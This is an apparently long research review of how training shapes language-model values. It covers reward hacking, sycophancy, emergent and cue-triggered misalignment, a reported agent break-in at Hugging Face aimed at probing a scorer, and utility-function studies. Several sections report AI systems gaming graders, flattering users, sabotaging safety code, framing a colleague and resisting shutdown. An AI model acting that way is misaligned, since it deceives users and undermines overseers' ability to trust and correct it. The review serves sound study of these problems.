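Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose one of eight responses cheats and earns 1, while seven honest attempts fail and earn 0. The cheating response has an advantage of about 2.6 and each honest one about −0.4, so training strengthens whatever computation produced the cheating. That computation need not have involved any reasoning about reward, and the reward need not appear in the model's input. Once all eight responses cheat, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so training stops changing the model even though the reward is at its maximum.

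Critics of Turner's argument can accept all of this and still expect models to seek reward. If a model works out what the grader will reward before it answers, and this scores better than following its habits, the algorithm strengthens that reasoning too. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, argued in 2022 that because human raters make mistakes, a capable model that understands its own training can get more reward by producing what raters will score highly than by doing what they want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about automatic graders. If a grader gives a valid proof and a convincing fabrication the same score, it gives the model no reason to prefer the proof. The paper suggests that many such experiences could teach a model to treat the grader as separate from the task. This is a hypothesis that ties together other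 researchers' findings, which also fit simpler explanations.

The effect of proxy training on a model's values depends a lot on how varied the training is. A model trained on a few kinds of task, each with its own shortcut, can do well by learning those shortcuts as habits. When training includes thousands of different checks, a sufficiently capable model benefits each time from working out what the check rewards. Experiments on small models may therefore understate how readily larger ones learn to seek reward.

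### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the clearest case of a model learning something unwanted from human approval. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) documented it in five AI assistants. When a user challenged its answers, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

The researchers traced part of the sycophancy to the ratings. In 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response a rater preferred. When users held a misconception, a reward model preferred a sycophantic response to a brief truthful one 95% of the time. It usually preferred a truthful response that also explained the error helpfully, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic response 45% of the time. The ratings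 were not the only cause, since the policy was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Optimising against the reward model then increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

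A small shift in the weight given to each reward signal can reverse a preference. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. The honest answer scores higher overall only if user ratings carry less than a third of the total weight.

The update did well on OpenAI's usual evaluations, and users in a limited test preferred it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. The limited test missed much the same problems as the new reward, since both relied on what users liked.

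Sycophancy alone doesn't show whether a model seeks approval or has a habit of agreeing, because both produce the same replies. Either way, it undermines consistency, because a sycophantic model can give opposite answers to users with opposite views. Some developers therefore train models to give the same answer whatever the user believes, a method that a later section covers.

### Rewarding the look of legal expertise

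Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, removed human approval from the reward. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words but gave no credit for correct answers. During training, the average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while correctness, which the researchers also logged, stayed flat, close to zero.

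The logged score stayed flat even though the model largely stopped answering questions. On 320 questions that it had not trained on, the model answered 90% before training and 11% afterwards, which is the main reason its share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7%. The score was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The average on these questions fell only from 0.10 to 0.03, because the drop in wrong answers nearly offset the drop in right ones.

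Sahoo and Shenk describe the result as strategic abstention and offer a proof that never answering is optimal under such a reward. But the proof assumes that a response can get the same reward with or without an answer, and under that assumption the model has little reason to withhold one. The length limit may explain more. The reward rose with length up to about 308 words, but the researchers cut every response off at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had asked for the answer at the end. Late in training, the average response nearly filled the limit, leaving no room for an answer.

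The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate a learned reluctance to answer from this truncation without testing the model at a higher limit. They also can't tell whether its legal reasoning changed, because it gave only about 35 answers after training. About 66% of those were right, compared with 56% before. The study also used only one model and one training run. It shows that a proxy can change behaviour drastically, but the change may not involve anything that should be called a value.

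### Does learned cheating spread?

A model trained to cheat on a narrow set of tasks can also start to misbehave in unrelated ways, which suggests that training teaches more than separate habits. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and several experiments have tested for it. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues collected more than a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the grading of small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and fine-tuned models to imitate them. The models went on to game new tasks and to choose less knowledgeable graders for themselves. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading. Some of its answers were fantasies about dictatorship, and it tried to avoid being shut down.

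Those models imitated cheating that people had selected. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning instead. They told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through extra training documents, and then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training programme that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned on every test they ran. When asked to work on code for safety research, including code for this project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

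The researchers found three ways to reduce the spread. The first was to prevent the model from cheating. The second was to make its safety training more varied, since ordinary safety training on chat conversations fixed its answers in chat but left it misaligned when it acted as an agent. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. This cut misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks.

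The inoculation result is hard to explain if reward for cheating is enough to make a model misaligned, because the model that cheated with permission and the one that cheated against its instructions both earned that reward. The result fits better with Turner's account, in which a model has to cheat against its instructions to strengthen whatever leads it to defy them.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the finding at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. Most runs learned to cheat, but wider misalignment was inconsistent. Of the runs that learned about cheating from their instructions, the most misaligned showed misaligned behavior only 4–6% of the time on average across six tests. One run that learned about cheating from documents averaged 13%, mostly because of a single test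 in which the model could frame a human colleague to expand its own role. That run framed the colleague 65% of the time, while a second run of the same model, differing only in its random seed, did so 39% of the time.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems after altering the tests to be wrong, so an honest solution would fail. They averaged ten measures of misalignment into a score between 0 and 1. Runs that learned to cheat scored 0.25–0.36, and inoculation prompting kept the score close to that of runs that never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no such benefit, but they accept that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars make their test hard to interpret.

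Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37–0.55, worse than with no inoculation. Part of the increase came from the documents themselves, which had raised misalignment on one test before any cheating began.

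Documents could still influence what the model learned from cheating. When a different set linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, the model reasoned that way more often once it had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association but don't easily override one from pretraining, such as a link between cheating and bad character. They tested one model in one training environment, and a larger or more specific set of documents might have worked.

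### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Some of these remedies may only confine bad behaviour to certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of ordinary chat and code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a string of Python code.

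| Flawed code in the training data | Model | Misaligned answers, usual form | Misaligned answers, Python form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The cue for misaligned answers could also be a topic. After GPT-4o was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, it gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

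Further training on as many as 10,000 examples of good behaviour left the models misaligned when prompts resembled the flawed code. In models trained with inoculation prompting, a prompt worded like the original inoculation could also bring back the misbehaviour, even if it meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when the models trained on their own responses or on data that included reasoning, both of which make training more like reinforcement learning.

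These experiments trained models by imitation rather than reward, so they don't directly show what a model learns from cheating on tests, but they are the best evidence here for habits tied to contexts. A model that answers the same question differently depending on the layout does not have the same values in both layouts, and a developer who tests only the usual layout would wrongly conclude that it does. The models learned more than simple copying, though, because their misaligned answers went well beyond anything in the training data.

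### Scorers and cheating in 2026

Cheating also complicates measurements of the most capable models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. In June 2026, METR found that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how cheating was scored, and METR did not consider its estimates robust. Suppose a model passes 60% of ten-hour tasks but cheats in a third of those passes. Its horizon is above ten hours if cheating counts as success, but below ten hours if cheating counts as failure, because the model then passes only 40% of the tasks.

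A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

Investigating the scorer is closer to seeking what a grader rewards than anything in the experiments above, because a fixed habit of cheating would not obviously lead agents to do it. But this is a judgement about motive in one incident, and the agents were being evaluated, so scoring was the obvious thing to think about. The incident doesn't show that the same agents would care about scores when nobody was grading their work.

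### Which stage of training sets a model's values?

Earlier stages of training may shape a model's values before it trains on rewards. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked when a model's expressed views change. The researchers asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points in training, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

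Supervised fine-tuning on two datasets quickly shifted the models' answers towards those in the data, although the datasets' creators had not set out to teach opinions on immigration. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, contains mostly neutral answers on such topics. Training on it raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, leans towards support, and training on it raised the same model's probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

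Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later training on standard preference data changes these views very little, but their own figures vary by topic. On climate change, one preference method raised support by 27 points and another by 20, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. On abortion, no method shifted any stance by more than 13 points.

They attribute the generally small changes to the comparison data, in which the preferred and rejected responses usually differ in style and seldom in stance. To test this, they wrote pairs of responses that took opposite sides. Direct preference optimisation on these pairs shifted the models substantially, especially towards views the models already favoured. RLHF with a KL penalty hardly shifted them, but weakening the penalty increased the shift, as the formula in the first section predicts.

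The study leaves out pretraining, which can affect the reward as well as the policy. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model keeps some of the leanings of the language model it starts from. They had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about love and relationships.

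The same difference appears in the language models before anyone turns them into graders. Christian and colleagues used the mathematics of RLHF in reverse to work out what reward would turn one model into another. Up to a constant factor and zero point, the reward for each word is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in the new model to its probability in the old one. This log ratio exaggerates changes in words that neither model would ever produce, so they multiplied it by the word's average probability in the two models. A rise from 10% to 40% scores 0.35, while a rise from one in a billion to one in a million scores almost nothing. For the change from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, "Freedom" scored highest, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love".

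The researchers trained reward models on both bases with identical data and settings to test whether human preferences would remove the difference. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Larger datasets reduced it further, and the two came close together at roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even then, a gap remained between models built on Qwen and the other two. These tests used one-word answers, so they don't show how much the leanings affect scores for full responses, where accuracy and style also matter.

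If a developer builds the policy and the reward model from the same base model, the policy may pick up that model's leanings through both the KL penalty and the reward.

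## Do language models choose as if they had one utility function?

Pretraining and later training both give a model tendencies, which could be a loose collection of habits or could fit together into one ranking of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of events, such as receiving a kayak and seeing global poverty fall by 10%, and tested whether a single utility function could explain the choices. They concluded that language models have coherent value systems, and that coherence increases as models become more capable.

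### Choosing between states of the world

The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some were gifts or chores for the model ("You receive $10"), and others were public events, such as a rise in interest rates or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question presented two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asked which implied state the model would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked a model each question 20 times and swapped the order of the two outcomes in half of the trials. They tested 23 models, the most capable of which date from 2024.

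Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked each model about only 8,965 of them, roughly 7%. They began with random pairs, then focused on pairs of outcomes that they had seldom compared and whose estimated utilities were close. They tested the fitted utilities on random pairs that they had kept out of the fit.

### The Thurstonian model

To turn the answers into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used a random utility model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, and assumes that the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher draw:

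P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while y has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The means differ by 0.6 and the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should pick x with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73%. If both standard deviations were half as large, the probability would be 88%.

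Unlike Bradley–Terry, the Thurstonian model lets some outcomes be noisier than others, so it can fit choices that violate strong stochastic transitivity, as in the first section's example of uneven noise. But it still requires the outcome with the higher mean utility to win more than half the time. A good fit is therefore evidence that a language model's majority choices follow one order, though its answers can vary around that order in many ways and still fit well.

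### How well one ranking predicts the choices

The researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with a simulated chooser that answered at random.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out majority choices that the utilities predicted | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Sets of three outcomes that formed a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

Confidence is the share of the 20 answers that chose the more popular outcome. The random chooser scores above 50% because 20 coin flips rarely split exactly evenly.

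Mazeika and colleagues give the cycle rates as logarithms, −1.61 for GPT-4o and −0.484 for the random chooser. Their chart uses base 10, which yields the percentages in the table. They also write that cycles occur less than 1% of the time in the largest models, but their figure for GPT-4o is about 2.5%. The random chooser's rate exceeds the 25% expected from independent coin flips, possibly because of how the researchers handled ties.

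The fit improved with capability, measured by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Across models, MMLU accuracy correlated at 0.76 with how well the utilities predicted choices. More capable models were also more confident and produced fewer cycles. The researchers treat rising confidence as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, something forced choices cannot show (see the first section).

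### Gambles, plans and delays

Like a Bradley–Terry score, a Thurstonian utility need not behave like a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. To test whether it did, the researchers added gambles to the options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0, and compared each gamble's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. If $100 had a utility of 0.4 and $0 a utility of −1.0, the gamble should have a utility of −0.3. A fitted value of 0.1 would be an error of 0.4.

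The average error fell steeply as capability rose (correlation −0.87), although it stayed well above zero. It also fell, less steeply, when the model had to estimate the odds itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should match an average over the possible candidates. The falling error is stronger evidence for a utility function than the ranking alone, because a chooser can rank prizes perfectly and still weigh chances badly. But gambles with even odds are a fairly easy test, because a model that rates a gamble as middling just because its description mentions one good prize and one bad one would also get them roughly right.

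The researchers then asked whether models value some outcomes as steps towards others. They wrote 20 small scenarios, such as one in which Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. If hard work matters only because of what it leads to, its utility should follow from those odds and the utilities of the possible outcomes. More capable models fit this pattern more closely. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic odds, under which hard work made promotion less likely. The utilities therefore seem to reflect how such scenarios usually turn out.

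Choices about money over time complicate the idea that a model has one utility function. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different amount after one to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which a payment n months away is worth 1/(1 + k × n) of its face value for some constant k. An exponential curve fitted them poorly. Mazeika and colleagues stress that hyperbolic discounting gives considerable weight to the distant future. But it can also make preferences reverse as time passes, which exponential discounting never does.

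Suppose k is 0.2. A payment of $1,150 in a month is worth 1,150/1.2, or $958, so the chooser takes $1,000 now. If both payments are a year further away, the $1,000 is worth $294 and the $1,150 is worth $319, so the chooser would rather wait for the larger one. When the year is up, it will prefer the $1,000 again. One utility function can describe such a chooser at any moment but not its plans from one year to the next. GPT-4o's curve implies such reversals if the model always measures delay from the moment of the question. The experiment did not test for them directly, because every comparison included an immediate payment.

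### Utilities in the activations, and across models

The researchers also looked for utilities inside the networks. They trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, to predict each outcome's utility from the activations when the model read that outcome alone. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe predicted choices hardly better than chance. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it predicted them almost as accurately as the fitted utilities did.

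The larger network therefore represents information that closely tracks its choices before it sees the alternative. A probe cannot establish that the network uses this information to choose. The same activations might encode how good most people would consider the outcome, which would predict the choices equally well if the model usually agrees with most people.

More capable models also had more similar utilities, even when different companies built them. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence and suspect that overlapping pretraining data causes it. That would fit the previous section's finding that reward models keep some leanings of their base models. Some of the convergence may come from measurement noise. If half the variation in each of two models' fitted utilities were noise, their correlation could not exceed about 0.5, even if the underlying utilities were identical.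 Small models answer less consistently, so noise alone would make their fitted utilities look less alike.

Most models had similar preferences over 150 US policy proposals, and the researchers judged those preferences to be left-leaning. They based this on a comparison with politicians simulated by a Llama model, so the result depends on how accurate the simulations were. In another experiment, more capable models assigned lower utility to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. The researchers note that this does not indicate that current models resist changes to their values.

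### Trading lives for lives

The paper's most contested result concerns exchange rates. For each good, such as lives saved in a particular country, the researchers estimated the utility of several quantities N and fitted a curve:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

The analysis excluded goods that the curve fitted poorly. Two quantities trade evenly if they have the same utility. Suppose the utility of saving N lives is 0.5 ln N + 1.00 for country X and 0.5 ln N + 2.15 for country Y. Saving one life in Y then has a utility of 2.15. Saving N lives in X has the same utility when 0.5 ln N = 1.15, so about 10 lives in X trade evenly with one in Y.

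By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Lives in Nigeria ranked highest among the eleven countries shown, followed by those in Pakistan and India, and lives in the United States ranked last. The model also traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life and ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers observe that the same model may deny ranking lives at all if someone asks it directly.

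An introduction to *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a follow-up by the blogger Arctotherium, summarises the original finding more bluntly, as GPT-4o valuing Nigerian lives roughly 20 times as much as American lives. Arctotherium applied a similar method to race and sex and found only one model that was approximately egalitarian on both.

Each of these exchange rates equals e raised to the power (gap in b)/a, where the gap measures how far the model favours one group and a measures how much it responds to numbers. In the example, halving a to 0.25 with the same gap would turn a rate of 10 to 1 into 100 to 1. A logarithmic curve already implies low sensitivity to numbers, since going from 10 lives to 100 adds only as much utility as going from 1 to 10. Large exchange rates may therefore come as much from low sensitivity to numbers as from favouring a country.

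### Good news or a choice?

Some readers objected that the question asks which of two observations implies a better state of the world, not who should live. An observation that lives were saved can also imply bad news. If ten people in Norway are saved from cholera, for example, Norway has probably had an outbreak. Ten people saved in a country where cholera is common is simply good news, so someone who valued all lives equally could prefer to hear that report.

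The researchers replied in an online discussion that their question was about terminal illness, which people suffer everywhere, so hearing of it should barely change one's view of a country's condition. This weakens the objection, although countries still differ in how many of their sick would survive without special rescue. The researchers agreed that they had meant to measure preferences between states of the world relative to an assumed baseline, and maintained that "valuing lives" was a fair description of the result.

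An informal rerun by a reader suggests that the wording matters. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much smaller differences between countries and religions when the question made clear that the model was choosing which outcome would happen. The researchers also said that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. A model that made such decisions in practice would probably reason first. Neither observation is as thorough as the original study.

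The missing baseline also affects comparisons between models. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that believed cancer had already been cured would place little value on news of a cure.

### Letting the model decline

Another objection is that forcing an answer can create a preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison with an option to express indifference. The high-level findings did not replicate, and the ranking of countries disappeared.

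A forced choice can magnify a trivial leaning. If a language model values two options equally but always breaks the tie the same way, it gives the same answer 20 times out of 20, and fitting a random utility model to those answers gives a large difference in utility. But tie-breaking alone would not produce an exchange rate of ten to one. A language model that chose by the number of lives and used the country only to break ties would still save nine Americans rather than one Japanese person. The country must have outweighed the number of lives in many of the forced choices to produce the published rates.

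The neutral option has its own weakness, because a model may have learned to give even-handed replies to sensitive questions regardless of what it would do under pressure. Changing the quantities would help to interpret its answer. Suppose a model reports indifference between ten lives in X and ten in Y, and also between ten in X and twenty in Y. If it valued the options in each pair equally, it would also have to value ten and twenty lives in Y equally. If it does not, "indifferent" would mean that it had no verdict or declined to give one, and no utility function could represent that.

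### When the order decides the answer

Models sometimes choose based on the order of the options. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. It picked $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. When the models had no firm preference between two options, GPT-4o tended to answer "A", while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B".

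When a model always answers "A", whichever outcome is listed first, Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference in a format that doesn't allow it. They average over both orders, so the model counts as choosing each outcome half the time and the pair enters the fit as a tie. For a wide range of models, this averaging made the utilities much better at predicting held-out choices, which the researchers take as strong evidence for their interpretation.

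However, averaging would also improve the fit if the order effect were an ordinary bias. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the utility of whichever outcome comes first. It would pick the first option whenever the two utilities differ by less than 0.3 and the better option in both orders whenever they differ by more, which is the pattern seen with the car. Averaging would improve the fit by canceling this bonus, but the model would still have a real preference in the pairs recorded as ties. In actual use, each question comes in only one order, so the bonus would decide those cases.

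GPT-4o's average confidence of 90.3% means that order can have entirely decided at most about 19% of the pairs, because a pair decided entirely by order has a confidence of 50% and no pair can exceed 100%. Order effects therefore complicate GPT-4o's close comparisons but cannot explain its overall ranking. Smaller models were less confident, so order could have decided more of their pairs.

### Changes that should not matter

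The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with several variations of the questions. They translated them into six other languages, added typos and odd spacing, reworded the request, and replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue. They also placed the questions after long passages of software engineering work. Utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, made almost no difference, with correlations above 0.99.

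These checks show that the broad ranking does not depend on one prompt. They give less support to the exchange rates, which depend on small differences in utility. Suppose utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation between two versions of the questions is 0.95. A typical outcome's utility then changes by about 0.32 between versions, and the gap between two outcomes changes by about 0.45. If a is 0.5, a change of 0.45 in the gap multiplies or divides an exchange rate by about 2.4.

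The same reasoning helps explain why Khan and colleagues found far less stability. They gave five leading models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and reversed the order of the options or asked for a written answer instead of a number. The models' answers often moved by more than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift of that size would rarely change how a model ranks an asteroid strike against a new kayak, but it could easily change which country's views the model appears to share.

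### What a good fit is evidence of

A utility function can fit choices very well even when they don't reflect anything we would call a value. For example, one would perfectly fit the choices of the word-counting grader from the first section. The 500 outcomes also vary so widely that many pairs have an obvious answer. If 80% of the pairs were obvious and the utilities predicted all of those but only 60% of the rest, their overall accuracy would still be 92%.

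Random choice is therefore a weak baseline. A stronger one would be a rule that picks the more pleasant description or guesses what most people would want. Chawla and colleagues run a stricter test, covered in the next section, that compares a single ordering with mixtures of several.

A single model can produce very different utility functions when told to play different characters. To place models on the political map, Mazeika and colleagues instructed a Llama model to answer as various politicians and fitted utilities to each. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The utilities that researchers find without such an instruction may belong to the assistant character that post-training creates, which another prompt could replace.

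That character still matters because it is the one most users encounter. Mazeika and colleagues also argue that its utilities extend beyond the forced choices. They asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The two kinds of answer therefore agree to some extent, though in both the model only describes a choice. A later section covers how models behave, including in a 2026 replication.

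### A test borrowed from consumer choice

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used a different method and found much less consistency. Seror gave 39 models five moral questions to answer on a scale from 0 to 5, including whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm and whether it is acceptable to use personal data without consent for the benefit of society. In each of 161 rounds, a model saw 100 possible sets of answers and had to choose one.

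The available sets changed from round to round according to a linear constraint, which works like a shopper's budget. A shopper with a fixed budget must give up some bread to buy more milk, and prices determine how much. Similarly, a model might have to move away from its preferred answer on honesty to get closer to its preferred answer on privacy. Seror varied the terms of this trade-off to observe which compromises each model made.

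Economists test such choices with the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If a model chooses X when Y is available, it reveals that it likes X at least as much as Y, and its later choices must not contradict this. For example, a model might pick 4 for honesty and 2 for privacy when it could have picked 3 for both. It violates GARP if it then picks 3 for both in a round where the limits allowed 4 and 2 with room to spare. The axiom also rules out contradictions that run through a chain of several choices. By Sydney Afriat's theorem, choices satisfy GARP if and only if maximising some utility function could have produced them.

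In Seror's test, a model passed at the 5% level if its choices were more consistent than 95% of simulated datasets of random choices from the same menus. The test did not require perfect consistency, because the 100 randomly drawn options might not include the one that a consistent model would have chosen. Two models passed at the stricter 1% level, seven at 5%, and nine at 10%.

If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have passed at the 5% level, and seven or more would have passed less than 1% of the time. Some models' moral answers therefore had real structure. But the test could not distinguish 30 of the 39 from random choosers, even at the 10% level. Every provider had at least one model that passed, as Seror emphasises, but this is little evidence about the typical model. The models that passed still violated GARP to some extent.

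More capable models also were not clearly more consistent. The seven models that passed at the 5% level included GPT-4 and a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. Mazeika and colleagues' probe found almost no trace of utilities in a model of that size. Because so few models passed, the small Llama model may have passed by chance.

Differences between the two studies could account for much of the gap. Comparing two plain outcomes is easier than searching a list of 100 rows of numbers. The models' moral preferences also seem to have been mild. For the models that passed at the 5% level, Seror estimated ideal answers between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the midpoint of the scale. A model with weak preferences among the possible compromises will look nearly random in its choices. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* offered much starker contrasts.

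Seror also found that when models could answer the five questions freely, they tended to express less support for using personal data without consent, restricting individual freedom and letting machines make moral decisions than their choices under constraints implied. Similarly, GPT-4o may deny ranking lives, even though its forced choices do rank them. In both cases the answer depends on how researchers ask, so a utility function fitted to one kind of question would mispredict answers to the other.

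## Which stricter tests do these preferences fail?

A ranking that predicts most choices within a fixed list of outcomes can still fail to predict choices when those outcomes change. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) altered outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and checked whether the models' choices moved in the right direction. They reason that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer A+, an improved version of A, to B. If it prefers A+ to A and A to B, but B to A+, its preferences form a cycle.

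### Ladders of better outcomes

Each of the study's 100 ladders contains seven versions of one outcome, ordered from worst to best, with the original in the middle. The versions differ in a single property. A ladder about a recession, for example, might run from the deepest recession to the mildest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, human reviewers flagged 35 ladders for revision, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then screened all 146 ladders.

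The researchers had each model compare every step of every ladder with the same 30 unrelated statements. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model chose the ladder's outcome. One ladder and one statement give a curve of seven win rates, one for each step, and each model produces 3,000 curves. A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next. A curve with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes, but it would fail if the fifth were 48%.

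The models also compared the steps of each ladder with one another. They picked the better step 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of their curves passed. The table gives the pass rates of the six models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
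| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The lowest pass rate, 10.1%, belonged to the base version of GLM-4.5, which has had no post-training.

Disagreement about what counts as better is unlikely to explain these failures. Opus 4.6 agreed with the intended order of the steps in more than 98% of direct comparisons, so when one of its curves falls, its choices usually conflict with its own ranking of the steps. Direct comparison is an easier task, though, because two steps of a ladder are nearly the same sentence and the model only has to notice which is better. To compare a mild recession with an unrelated personal achievement, it needs some way of weighing the two.

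### How much the pass rate can bear

The screening helped produce the high score on direct comparisons. A ladder was kept only if GPT-5.5 ordered at least 95% of its pairs correctly and put all seven shuffled steps in the right order, so the remaining ladders were ones a language model could already sort accurately.

A third check, which tested whether each step changed only the intended property, was much more lenient. GPT-5.5 judged all six steps clean in only 9 of the 146 ladders. The researchers dropped the 22 with strong evidence against them and kept the 115 inconclusive ones as candidates. At least 91 of the final 100 ladders therefore contain a step that the judge did not clearly approve. If a step also changed something else, a model could reasonably like the new version less when comparing it with an unrelated statement. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some neighbouring steps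 may also be too similar for a model to tell apart.

The pass mark is also strict, because a whole curve fails if the win rate falls by even one answer in 20 from one step to the next. If a model's true win rate were 50% at two neighbouring steps and each answer were an independent draw, the second step would score lower than the first about 44% of the time by chance. The researchers reduced this problem by setting the sampling temperature to 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. They also report that most win rates were close to 0 or 100%, so many of the falls were probably larger than one answer.

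In another respect the test is lenient, because flat curves pass. If a model prefers every outcome on a ladder to an asteroid strike, the win rate is 100% at every step and the curve passes. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed on 80.1% of curves, but only 58.0% of its curves rose by a statistically significant amount, so at least 22% passed without a significant rise. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning showed significant rises more often, on about 86% of curves, but passed on only 25%, so at least 61% of its curves rose overall but dipped along the way.

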